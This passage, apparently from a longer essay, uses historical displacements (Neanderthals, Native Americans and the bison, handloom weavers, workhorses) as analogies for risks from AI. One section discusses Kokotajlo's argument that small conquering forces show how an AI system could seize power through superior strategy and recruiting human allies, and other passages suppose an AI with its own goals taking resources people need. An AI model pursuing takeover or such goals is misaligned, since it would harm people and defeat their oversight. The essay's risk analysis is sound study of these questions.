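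Kolodny and Feldman's model suggests a different risk, that AI could displace people without being better than them at anything. AI systems, like plants that people keep sowing, are resupplied from outside, so their losses may be temporary when people's are not. But the model assumes that newcomers can fill any vacancy that comes to them by chance, whereas people can decide which roles to give AI.

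The story of a cleverer rival may also appeal to people for reasons other than the evidence. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) argue in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of their time.

### The five questions for the Neanderthals

1. *By what route did the harm come?* Probably through competition for food, made worse by the isolation of small groups. Violence and disease may have contributed.

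2. *Did the newcomer need the incumbent?* No. Modern humans had lived in Africa without Neanderthals.

3. *Could the incumbent move, or live another way?* Southern Spain may have been a refuge for a few thousand years. Some Neanderthals had children with the newcomers.

4. *How fast was the change compared with adaptation?* It took a few thousand years across Europe, long enough for Neanderthals to learn new skills, though perhaps not in places where the overlap was short.

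5. *Who could have stopped it, and at what cost?* Probably nobody. A band might have defended its own valley, but the decline of the species was too slow and too widespread for anyone on either side to notice.

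## Native Americans after 1492: disease, forced labour and loss of land

Colonists and Native Americans left many records of what followed Columbus's voyage in 1492, whereas nobody recorded the end of the Neanderthals. Within about a century most of the people of the Americas had died, and over the next three centuries the survivors' descendants lost most of their land. Epidemics killed the largest number, but Europeans also conquered, enslaved and expelled people deliberately. The displacement was therefore only partly unintended, and the unintended harm and deliberate policy made each other worse.

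### Estimating the loss

Nobody counted the population in 1492. The first reliable censuses came decades later, after epidemics that sometimes arrived before the Europeans did. Researchers therefore estimate it from tribute lists, army sizes, baptism records and the remains of houses. To work out a population from a tribute list, for example, a historian has to guess how many people lived in each house, how much each house paid and how many people paid nothing.

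Different guesses lead to very different totals. Most modern estimates for Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) go back to one report by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, yet they range from 60,000 people to 8 million. Estimates for Mexico range from under 3 million to over 52 million.

In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) estimated the population of the Americas before 1492 from 119 published estimates for seven regions. They added up every possible combination of regional estimates. The median total was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals lay between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Earlier scholars had proposed about 40 million, 54 million and 112 million.

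Koch and colleagues chose not to judge the quality of the studies, an obvious weakness because a careless estimate counts as much as a careful one, and estimates based on the same report count separately. Their result is a fair summary of what scholars have thought, but the scholars may have been wrong. Robert Dull, who had studied the same question, praised the work but objected that a study of a whole hemisphere loses detail, according to *European Contact with the Americas May Have Triggered Global Cooling* (2019). He wanted separate models for rainforest, grassland and other environments.

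Koch and colleagues put the population in about 1600 at 6 million, the middle of five published estimates. A fall from 60.5 million in 1492 to 6 million is a loss of 90 percent. This percentage is more certain than the size of the 1492 population. The loss would be 85 percent if 40 million people had lived in the Americas in 1492, and 95 percent if 112 million had. Only the lowest estimates of the 1492 population imply much smaller losses, and their proponents assumed that colonial censuses also described the population before contact.

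### Why the epidemics killed so many people

Europeans and enslaved Africans brought smallpox, measles, influenza, typhus and other diseases new to the Americas. Most of these diseases had originally passed to people from farm animals. Native Americans kept few domestic animals, which is probably why so few diseases travelled the other way.

Suppose each person with smallpox would infect five others if nobody were immune. In a European town where four people in five had already survived the disease, each case would lead to only one more, and most of the sick would be children. In a town where nobody had ever had the disease, one case would lead to 5 new cases after about two weeks, then 25, 125, 625 and, after about ten weeks, 3,125. Parents would fall ill at the same time as their children, leaving few people to carry water, cook or bring in the harvest.

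A smallpox epidemic in 1520 killed an estimated 30 to 50 percent of the people of Mexico. The Black Death had killed a similar share of Europeans, but Native Americans faced more diseases. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major ones, and someone who survived influenza could still die of smallpox or measles. If eight diseases each killed 30 percent of the people still alive, about 6 percent of the population would be left.

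In 1976, the historian Alfred Crosby called such outbreaks "virgin soil epidemics", meaning epidemics among people who have had no previous contact with a disease and are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". The idea appealed to historians who were abandoning stories of European cultural superiority and wanted a more scientific explanation, according to Bunk, a website about American history. But it made the collapse look like an inevitable result of contact, for which nobody was much to blame.

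In *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003), Jones criticised later writers' use of Crosby's definition, complaining that countless authors had attributed the devastation to some immune inadequacy in Native Americans themselves. "Lack of immunity" can mean a lack of either acquired immunity or inherited resistance. People acquire immunity to measles by recovering from it, and European children had to do so too. Inherited resistance would be a real difference between populations. Native Americans descend from a fairly small group of founders and have less genetic diversity than Asians, which could have helped some pathogens to spread. However, Koch and colleagues report that there is no evidence that genetic differences made the epidemics more severe.

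A lack of acquired immunity can explain a terrible first epidemic, but not a decline that lasted more than a century. The survivors of smallpox were immune to it, and later generations could acquire immunity in childhood, as Europeans did. Europe's population eventually recovered from the Black Death. Something else must have kept Native populations from recovering, or made each new disease deadlier than it would otherwise have been.

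In *Beyond Germs*, Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund (2015) collected work by archaeologists, anthropologists and historians on causes of Native American population decline other than disease. Cameron and colleagues accept that the new diseases were devastating but think many writers have exaggerated their effect. War, enslavement, the seizure of land and forced removals helped cause epidemics and raised the number of deaths. Hungry and exhausted people are more likely to die of an infection. People who flee an army or a slave raid can carry disease with them, and separated families have fewer children.

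The Caribbean offers some of the best evidence for this view. In 1508 the Spanish counted only 60,000 Native people on Hispaniola, ten years before the first well-documented smallpox epidemic there. In *The Other Slavery* (2016), the historian Andrés Reséndez attributed this early collapse mainly to slavery, overwork and hunger. The Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci also stressed forced labour, which took people away from their fields and families. He contrasted this with the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, where priests largely shielded the Guaraní from settlers who wanted their labour. Epidemics struck the missions repeatedly, yet their population grew for long periods. Disease may still have contributed to the collapse on Hispaniola, since Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak there to 1497.

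A simple calculation shows how much these other causes could matter. Suppose eight epidemics strike in a century, and the population grows at a steady rate apart from them. The share of the population left at the end is

(1 − d)⁸ × (1 + g)¹⁰⁰

- d is the share of people who die in each epidemic.
- g is the yearly growth rate without epidemics.

| Deaths in each epidemic | Growth without epidemics | Population left after a century |
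|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 percent a year | 45 percent |
| 20 percent | None | 17 percent |
| 30 percent | 1 percent a year | 16 percent |
| 30 percent | None | 6 percent |

The rates are invented to illustrate the critics' case. The diseases are the same in every row, but if hunger raises the death rate in each epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and forced labour prevents any growth between epidemics, the population loses almost all its members instead of about half.

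Crosby and his critics disagree less than it may seem. Koch and colleagues still regard epidemics as the main cause of death, but they cite Crosby for the point that conquest made the diseases deadlier. The two sides still disagree about how many people would have died if the newcomers had only traded. Probably a great many would have, but the calculation and the Paraguayan missions both suggest that a loss of 90 percent was not inevitable.

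### Why needing labour did not protect the labourers

Spanish colonists needed Native Americans to mine gold and silver and grow food for them, whereas grey squirrels had no use for red squirrels. Under the encomienda system, the Spanish Crown granted a colonist the right to demand labour or tribute from a particular community, which gave the colonist a reason to keep its people alive.

The colonists' need for labour gave them only a weak reason to keep their workers alive. A man who hoped to go home rich within a few years gained little if his workers were still healthy ten years later. Colonists in the Caribbean could also replace workers who died with captives from other islands and, later, with enslaved Africans, so their need for labour did not protect any particular labourer.

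Epidemics made the demands heavier for survivors. Suppose a town of 100 households owes 100 loads of maize a year, and disease wipes out 30 of them. Until an official reduces the town's tribute, each remaining household owes 43 percent more, while many of its members are sick or grieving. If they then go hungry, the next epidemic will kill more of them.

Las Casas and others told the Spanish court what was happening to Native people, and the Crown had its own reason to listen, because it lost tribute when its subjects died. The New Laws of 1542 banned the enslavement of Native people and restricted the encomienda. In response, colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the king's viceroy, and the Crown withdrew some of the restrictions. By then nobody in authority could claim not to know what was happening. Those who profited from the system wanted silver and accepted that Native people would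 die producing it.

English colonists further north mostly wanted land. They had less use for the people already living on it, and so less reason to keep them there.

### Pigs, cattle and sheep

Settlers' animals deprived Native Americans of the use of land even where no settler had yet claimed it. In *Changes in the Land* (1983), the historian William Cronon described how colonists in New England let their pigs and cattle roam. Native farmers had never needed fences because they kept no grazing animals. The cattle trampled and ate the farmers' maize, and the pigs dug up their grain stores and the clam beds along the shore.

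No colonist kept a pig in order to starve his neighbours, but the harm did not stay unknowing for long. In 1642 the Narragansett leader Miantonomi warned that hogs were spoiling the clam banks and that his people would starve. Native farmers also complained to colonial courts, which sometimes awarded them compensation. But the courts increasingly expected them to fence their fields, so the cost of keeping animals out fell on people who owned none. (Pollution from industry run by AI could harm people in a similarly incidental way.)

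Sheep may have done even more damage in the Valle del Mezquital, a dry valley north of Mexico City where Native farmers had built dams, irrigation channels and terraces. Elinor Melville argued in *A Plague of Sheep* (1994) that Spanish flocks multiplied until they stripped the hillsides of plants, and that much of the farmland had become thorny scrub by the end of the sixteenth century. The sheep then ran short of food and their numbers fell. Other researchers have disputed how severe the damage was and how much of it the sheep caused.

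Melville's case also depends on the epidemics. Healthy farmers could have mended their terraces and chased away stray animals. After disease had killed most of the farmers, flocks moved into the empty fields, and Spanish owners later claimed the land as pasture. The Spanish gained this land through deaths they mostly had not planned.

### How the Plains bison disappeared

On the Great Plains, peoples such as the Lakota and the Comanche lived mainly on bison, or buffalo. They ate the meat and made clothes and tents from the hides and tools from the bones. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. Settlers took more than a hundred years to eliminate those east of the Mississippi, by farming their range and hunting them for food. The remaining 10 to 15 million lived on the Great Plains, where farms covered less than 1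 percent of the land in 1860. After 1870, hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years, and by the late 1880s fewer than 100 wild bison remained on the Plains.

The slaughter of the bison began with a change in leather-making. Until then, traders had mainly wanted the thick winter coats, which they sold as robes. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hide into tough leather for boot soles and machine belts, so bison became worth shooting at any time of year.

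Taylor explains why the hunting did not slow down as the animals became scarce. In his economic model, a hunter earns

p × α × S

- p is the price of a hide.
- α (alpha) is the hunter's skill.
- S is the size of the herd.

A hunter carried on for as long as he earned more from hunting than he could elsewhere. A large supply of hides would normally lower the price and drive hunters away, but bison leather competed with cattle leather from all over the world, so even a million extra hides hardly changed the price. No one effectively owned the herds, so a hunter who spared an animal left it for the next man. Only the shrinking of the herd could discourage hunting, and that happened far too late. A hunter who earned ten times a labourer's wage from a full herd would keep shooting until only a tenth of the animals were left.

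Taylor calculates that the Plains herds could have replaced losses of at most about 750,000 bison a year. Over a million hides reached Britain and France in 1875 alone. He estimates that the United States exported about six million hides between 1871 and 1883, which means that hunters killed almost nine million bison, because they wasted many.

These figures are indirect because American trade records did not separate bison hides from cattle hides. To check them, Taylor examined where other countries got their raw hides. During the slaughter of the southern herd, the American share of British and French imports rose about tenfold, from around 0.5 percent to around 5 percent. Canada, which already bought most of its hides from the United States, had no similar rise. This pattern fits European demand for bison leather much better than it fits a general increase in American cattle.

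### What the army and the government wanted

Some officials cared whether the Lakota starved, though the hide hunters did not. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) reports that Plains nations gave up large areas in treaties of 1867 and 1868 in return for payments and the exclusive right to hunt the remaining herds. The government did not enforce that right when the hide hunters came.

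Columbus Delano, the cabinet member responsible for Native affairs, wrote in 1873, "I would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo". He thought its loss would make Native people depend on farming sooner. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to ban everyone except Native hunters from killing female bison, but President Grant let it lapse by not signing it. Several generals also said that destroying the herds would weaken Native resistance.

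Historians disagree about how many bison the army killed. Taylor points out that nobody has found a secret order to eliminate the bison, and that the known accounts describe soldiers killing tens or hundreds at a time, not hundreds of thousands. Feir and colleagues think the army played a larger part, especially in the north. Far fewer hides left the northern Plains than the southern Plains, and they think this may be because soldiers in the north killed bison without selling the hides. But Taylor notes that the trade in winter robes had already thinned the northern herd, so the low exports are weak evidence that soldiers killed many bison there.

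Whatever the soldiers did, the government could have stopped the export trade at little cost. It already limited the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year. Patrolling the Plains would have been difficult, but the hides left through a few large ports, where, as Taylor suggests, officials could have taxed them. In August 1872 a report in the London *Times* predicted that the trade would wipe out the herds within a few years. Congress and the president had other crises to deal with, and ignorance may explain part of the delay, but Delano foresaw the loss and welcomed what it would do to Native people.

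### What the loss did to the bison nations

Feir and colleagues measured the damage by comparing nations that had relied on bison with nations that never had. They started with the heights of nearly 9,000 Native Americans, which a team under the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded around 1890 to 1903. Children who go hungry tend to become shorter adults. The effect of losing the bison is then

(H₂ − H₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

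- H₁ and H₂ are the average heights of people from bison nations who were born before and after the bison disappeared.
- C₁ and C₂ are the same averages for the other nations.

Subtracting the change in the other nations' average height removes the effect of anything that influenced all Native Americans alike. Before the slaughter of the bison, people from the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than other Native Americans and among the tallest people in the world. Among those born afterwards, average height fell by 2 to 3 centimetres relative to the other nations, eliminating nearly all of that advantage.

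The comparison assumes that heights in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the slaughter. This is plausible, because they had changed in much the same way among people born before it. The harm was probably greater than the measurements show, since the researchers could not measure children who had died.

By the early twentieth century, child mortality in the bison nations was 16 percentage points higher than in the other nations, and their members were 19 points less likely to report an occupation. Their income per person has remained about 25 percent lower on average to this day. These gaps are weaker evidence than the height data, because no census shows how the nations compared before the slaughter. But Feir and colleagues found that differences in farmland, self-government and the later division of reservations into private plots did not explain the lasting income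 gap.

The nations had few ways to adapt. Horses, which spread north from Spanish territory, had made hunting so much easier that some peoples had given up farming for it. When the bison were gone, people ate horses, mules and spoiled food, and some sold the bison bones left on the Plains for fertiliser. People generally needed an official's permission to leave a reservation. Cattle ranching would have suited their skills and land, but officials resisted it and promoted farming. Nations with better access to credit in 1870 recovered more, because they could move into other kinds of work.

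The Mandan lived in bison country but relied mainly on farming, which gave them a broader niche. Smallpox still killed most of them in 1837.

### Unknowing, indifferent and hostile harm in the Americas

Europeans caused the earliest epidemics unknowingly. Nobody in 1520 understood how smallpox spread, and the Spaniards wanted living subjects. There were later exceptions, as in 1763, when British officers at Fort Pitt tried to infect Delaware envoys by giving them blankets from a smallpox hospital. Nobody knows whether the attempt worked.

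Mine owners, ranchers and hide hunters wanted silver, pasture or leather. They were mostly indifferent to the harm they caused Native Americans, and carried on after it had become plain. Slave raids, massacres and expulsions, however, were hostile acts. Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, for example, the United States forced whole nations to move west of the Mississippi, and thousands of Cherokee died as a result.

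We can't divide the deaths neatly among these motives. Suppose measles kills 10 of every 100 well-fed people but 30 of every 100 who are starving because soldiers burned their crops. In a starving village of 100, all 30 of the dead would have survived without the measles, and 20 of them would have survived without the soldiers. The percentages of deaths caused by disease and by war therefore add up to more than 100.

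Unintended harm also made deliberate harm easier. Epidemics killed army commanders and left fields untended, and settlers then claimed the land as vacant, with courts to confirm their title. Disease similarly opened woods to grey squirrels. Deliberate policy in turn made unintended harm worse. When colonial governments moved scattered families into compact towns, infections could spread more easily. When the United States confined the Plains nations to reservations, it cut off their usual ways of escaping famine.

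The slaughter of the bison is the clearest example of unintended and intended harm working together. European boot-makers and American hunters started it without aiming to harm anyone. Officials could have restrained it, but some of them wanted Native Americans weakened, so they let it continue. Harm from AI could continue for the same reason if a system with no malice towards anyone happened to weaken people whom someone powerful wanted weakened.

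### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for AI takeover

Some writers on AI focus more on the conquests than on the epidemics. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the conquests led by a few Spanish and Portuguese commanders are precedents for an AI takeover.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque had taken several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

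According to Kokotajlo, these men had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. Their weapons and ships were better, but not overwhelmingly so. He thinks experience also gave them an advantage in strategy and diplomacy. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, while the Incas knew nothing about it. An AI system might therefore take over without miraculous technology, by being somewhat better than people at planning and at finding human allies.

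The main objection was that disease largely explained the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico it struck Tenochtitlan before the final siege. In most of tropical Africa, disease killed the Europeans instead, and they conquered little until the late nineteenth century. If this is right, the conquests are a warning about pandemics and much weaker evidence of what cunning can achieve.

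Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox arrived. The disease also killed Cortés's Native allies. Even a loss of 90 percent would not explain the result, because an army that outnumbers its enemy by 1,000 to 1 would still outnumber it by 100 to 1 after losing nine tenths of its soldiers. For a time he accepted that a takeover might require a period of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading several long histories of the conquests.

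The arithmetic is correct, but it reduces a society to its number of soldiers. His critics thought that an epidemic on this scale destroys the chain of command, so the survivors can't act together at all. The death rates support him on this point. The first epidemics in Mexico and Peru killed perhaps a third to a half of the people, about the same share as the Black Death killed in Europe, and Europe's kingdoms survived.

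Other parts of his argument are weaker. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 Native warriors, many of whom hated Aztec rule. That looks more like a rebellion with foreign help than the victory of a tiny force. He accepts that allies mattered and reasonably concludes that an AI takeover might begin as a conflict between groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. But that also means divisions among the incumbents may matter more than the newcomer's ability.

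The military gap may also have been wider than he supposed. Neither empire had horses, steel or experience of stopping cavalry, all of which Europe and Asia had had since ancient times. He also found Afonso by looking for another success, and he dismissed the idea that there had been many failures. Notable failures include Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition, which landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, of whom four reached Mexico alive. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. The conquests therefore support the claim that a small force can occasionally take over a much larger society, but they do not show how often it would succeed.

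These conquests were also the work of hostile newcomers with clear plans. They are evidence about how large an advantage an AI system would need if it wanted to seize power, but hardly any evidence about whether an indifferent one would harm people. Even in Mexico, the conquest and the population decline were separate events. Cortés took the capital in only two years, but the Native population went on shrinking for more than a century under his successors.

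### The five questions in Spanish America and on the Plains

| | Mexico and the Caribbean in the sixteenth century | The Great Plains after 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| By what route did the harm come? | Epidemics, which war, forced labour and hunger made deadlier, and the loss of fields to livestock | Hide hunters killed the bison, and the government confined people to reservations |
| Did the newcomer need the incumbent? | Yes, for labour, but colonists could often replace workers who died | No. Settlers wanted the land |
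| Could the incumbent move, or live another way? | Some fled, but disease could travel with them | Hardly. Officials restricted travel and supported only farming |
| How fast was the change compared with adaptation? | New epidemics arrived before the population could recover from earlier ones | The herds disappeared in little more than a decade, less than one human generation |
| Who could have stopped it, and at what cost? | Nobody could have kept the diseases out for long. The Spanish Crown could have limited forced labour, but colonists rebelled when it tried | The United States government, by keeping its treaties or taxing exports of hides |

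## Weavers and horses: displacement through wages and prices

Mill owners and tractor makers displaced Britain's handloom weavers and America's workhorses without needing to attack them. Power looms and tractors did the same work more cheaply, so the work of weavers and horses lost its value. The weavers sank into poverty, and their trade died out over several decades. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million to about 3 million.

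### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers made cloth at home, and merchants paid them by the piece. Spinning machines at first made them prosperous. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still had to weave it by hand, so merchants competed for weavers. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work. The trade was easy to learn, and thousands of people took it up, including many spinners who had lost their own work to machines.

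The power loom, which wove cloth in factories, drove down the wages of handloom weavers. In 1806 they earned about 20 shillings a week, twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 they earned just over 8 shillings, less than the factory workers, and by 1830 about 6. Near Colne in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After rent and loom repairs, the family in 1833 had less than 8 shillings a week left for food, clothes and everything else.

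Prices changed too, so Acemoglu and Johnson adjust the figures with a cost-of-living index by the economic historian Robert Allen. On this measure, weavers' earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee found a similar fall in 1835, when it calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings could buy. The average fell from 281 around 1800 to 103 around 1820. Weavers petitioning for help had a reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same poverty.

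| Year | Handloom weavers | Workers in cotton factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

The power loom probably explains only part of the fall in earnings. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and in the first decade of the century they had hardly been faster than handlooms. Meanwhile, newcomers kept entering the trade as pay fell, and weavers worked longer hours to make up for lower rates, so they produced even more cloth for merchants to sell. The power loom was decisive from the 1820s. By the middle of that decade, one boy minding two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

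The number of weavers stayed near its peak until the early 1830s, long after factory workers had begun to earn more. Some weavers hated the idea of factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. No other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ so many men. History Today's *A (Working) Woman's Place* describes how weavers' wives and daughters went to work in the mills.

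In the especially hard slump of 1825 to 1827, between half and three quarters of the weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Those with work earned 5 to 8 shillings a week while the prices of bread and cheese doubled. Families sold their furniture and lived on oatmeal and water. Weavers had already tried strikes and petitions for a minimum wage. In April 1826 they spent four days smashing power looms, largely sparing other property. The government refused to pay for relief, arguing that employers would then cut wages further.

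Historians have not established how many weavers died early from poverty. The historian E. P. Thompson claimed that many did, and parish records from 1826 list large numbers of early deaths in east Lancashire. Other historians dispute his account, and few researchers have searched the archives to test it. The trade also shrank as old weavers died and young people chose other work. Wages across Britain began to rise steadily in the mid to late 1830s, about thirty years after weavers' pay started to fall.

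### Why railways needed horses and tractors did not

Railways at first increased the demand for horses' work, as spinning machines had for weavers' work. As railways spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules grew from about 4.9 million in 1850 to 27.2 million in 1910, according to the US Department of Agriculture bulletin *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925). The 1850 figure leaves out animals kept off farms, so the actual growth was somewhat smaller than the difference between these figures. The historian Matthew Lowenstein notes that some people had expected canals and railways to make horses obsolete.

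Suppose horses haul 100 tonnes of grain a week to a port 100 kilometres away, which is 10,000 tonne-kilometres of work. A railway then takes over all but 5 kilometres of the journey. For the same amount of grain, the horses' work falls to 500 tonne-kilometres. But if farmers ship 30 times as much grain because transport is cheaper, the horses' work rises to 15,000. If lorries carry the grain all the way from farm to port, the horses have no work, however much grain is shipped.

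City haulage grew in much the same way. According to a history on Microsoft's website, the number of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, rose by 311 percent in New York and 675 percent in Chicago between 1890 and 1900.

On farms, machines replaced horses one task at a time. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. Until then, farmers who bought a tractor usually needed horses as well. In 1940, four fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules, though by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed them.

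The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. By 1954 tractors outnumbered them, 4.69 million to 4.1 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026). Many of the remaining animals did very little work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a 1956 survey in which two thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

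Most of this decline happened because breeders produced fewer foals. A breeder made money only if a grown horse sold for more than it cost to raise. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the ratio of price to cost fell permanently by 10 percent, the number of foals per horse fell by about 7 to 9 percent. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. In 1940 only 6 percent of the animals that disappeared from farms were killed for animal food in federally inspected slaughterhouses, but by 1956 the share was 49 percent.

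Falling prices also delayed the horses' replacement. Allowing for inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and feed became cheaper, so some farmers kept their horses a little longer. The weavers similarly kept working by accepting lower pay. An incumbent that becomes cheaper can survive beside a better competitor for years, but only until its earnings no longer cover its upkeep.

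### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists have a well-known reason to expect that an incumbent will still have work after a more capable newcomer arrives. In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In his example, England needs 100 hours of labour to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for cloth and 80 for wine. To have one unit of each, England must work 220 hours and Portugal 170, figures that *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also uses. If England instead makes two units of cloth and Portugal two units of wine, and they trade a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, each country still has one unit of both, but England works only 200 hours and Portugal 160.

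England has a comparative advantage in cloth because it gives up less wine than Portugal does for each unit of cloth it makes. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something unless their abilities differ by the same proportion at every task.

The same reasoning applies to a horse and a tractor. Suppose a tractor can plough 10 acres or haul 20 loads in a day, and a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 4 loads. The tractor is better at both, but the horse should do the hauling. Its 4 loads save the tractor a fifth of a day, which is enough time to plough 2 acres, while the horse could plough only 1 acre in a whole day.

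Whether the horse is worth keeping is a separate question. If a tractor costs $10 a day and can haul 20 loads in that time, each load costs 50 cents, so no one will pay more than $2 for the four loads a horse can haul in a day. If the horse's feed and stable cost $1.50 a day, the horse is worth keeping. Now suppose that tractors become twice as fast at both jobs and still cost $10 a day.

| | First tractor | Faster tractor |
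|---|---|---|
| Acres ploughed in a day | 10 | 20 |
| Loads hauled in a day | 20 | 40 |
| Cost of hauling one load by tractor | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Most that a horse can earn in a day | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Daily cost of keeping the horse | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The horse is as strong as before and still has a comparative advantage in hauling. Its four loads still free the tractor to plough two more acres. But ploughing has become so cheap that ploughing those two acres is worth only $1, and the farmer loses 50 cents each day he keeps the horse.

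Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that an incumbent can do something useful, but not that the work will pay for its food, because Ricardo's theory only compares ways of using workers who already exist. The calculation also assumes that farmers can buy as many tractors as they want at the same price. If tractors were scarce, farmers would pay more for the horse's help.

Ricardo came to doubt that machinery always benefits workers. In 1817 he wrote that no new machine entirely replaces human labour. Four years later he added a chapter on machinery to his main book, and wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee about poverty. No one has found direct proof of this, and some historians think he still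 expected machinery to benefit workers in the long run.

### Famine as a loss of the means to buy food

People whose earnings fall below the cost of food can starve even where food is plentiful. The Indian economist Amartya Sen made this central to his theory of famine. He used the word "entitlement" for all the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it with wages or savings, or receiving it from the state. A famine can happen when many people's entitlements collapse, even if the total food supply does not.

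His main example was the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then part of British India, which killed two to three million people. As Osmani explains in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, Sen denied that a food shortage had caused it. According to his critic Peter Bowbrick in *Professor Sen's version*, Sen calculated that Bengal had at least 11 percent more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine. Sen thought that wartime spending had raised incomes for some groups, who bought more rice and drove up its price. Subsidised food largely protected Calcutta's residents, but rural labourers had to pay the higher prices.

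Bowbrick reports in *Professor Sen's explanations examined* that farm wages fell while people sold their possessions to buy food at 4 to 20 times its normal price. He estimates that Bengalis normally spent about 90 percent of their income on food. If a labourer's income stays the same and the price of food quadruples, he can buy only 28 percent as much food as before, even if he spends all his income on it. At ten times the normal price, he can buy 11 percent.

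Historians still debate how much food Bengal had. Critics such as Bowbrick think the harvest was worse than Sen believed and that a real shortage started the famine. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of a famine without a shortage. But a shortage alone would not explain why farm labourers starved while most people in Calcutta ate. Sen's theory best explains who goes hungry, and it also fits the weavers of 1826, who could not afford bread that others were buying.

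His idea leads to a simple test. A person can stay alive without running down savings if

w + p + s ≥ c

- w is what the person earns by working.
- p is income from property, such as rent or dividends.
- s is support from family, charity or the state.
- c is the cost of food and other necessities.

A competitor can push people below this line by lowering w, as the power loom did. It can also raise c by buying the same food or land, as the richer buyers did in Bengal.

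### Lowenstein's argument from horses to people

Lowenstein, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, applied the history of the horse to AI in a 2023 talk. For about 6,000 years, he said, people needed more horses as they became richer and invented better tools. Early industrial technology continued this pattern, and people who had predicted the end of the horse looked foolish. By about 1920, machines could do almost anything a horse could, and do it better, so economic growth no longer increased demand for horses.

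He concludes that people could benefit from AI for a long time and then become obsolete quite suddenly. An AI system with its own goals would have better uses for the land and other resources that keep people alive, even if it did not dislike them. He points out that people are fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep growing feed for 25 million of them. American horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960.

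People kept some horses because they were fond of them. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, more than in 1960, and that people kept almost all of them for recreation. A rich society can therefore afford to keep many animals it does not need. But the 1999 population was only about a fifth of the peak, so affection alone did not come close to maintaining the old numbers.

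*Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts how the economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that technology might replace workers as it had replaced horses. By 1982 US unemployment had passed 10 percent and he seemed to be right, but it later fell. His failed forecast is good evidence that people are harder to replace than horses, though it cannot show that they will remain so. The horse's last tasks also looked safe until small improvements such as rubber tyres let tractors take them over.

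Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) is more hopeful than Lowenstein. Thompson argues that if people could move from one powerful AI to another, the AIs would have to treat them well enough to stop them leaving. He also argues that a single AI that ruled everyone would profit more from taxing people's output than from ruining them. But both arguments assume that people produce more than they cost to support, unlike a horse that earns $1 a day and costs $1.50 to keep.

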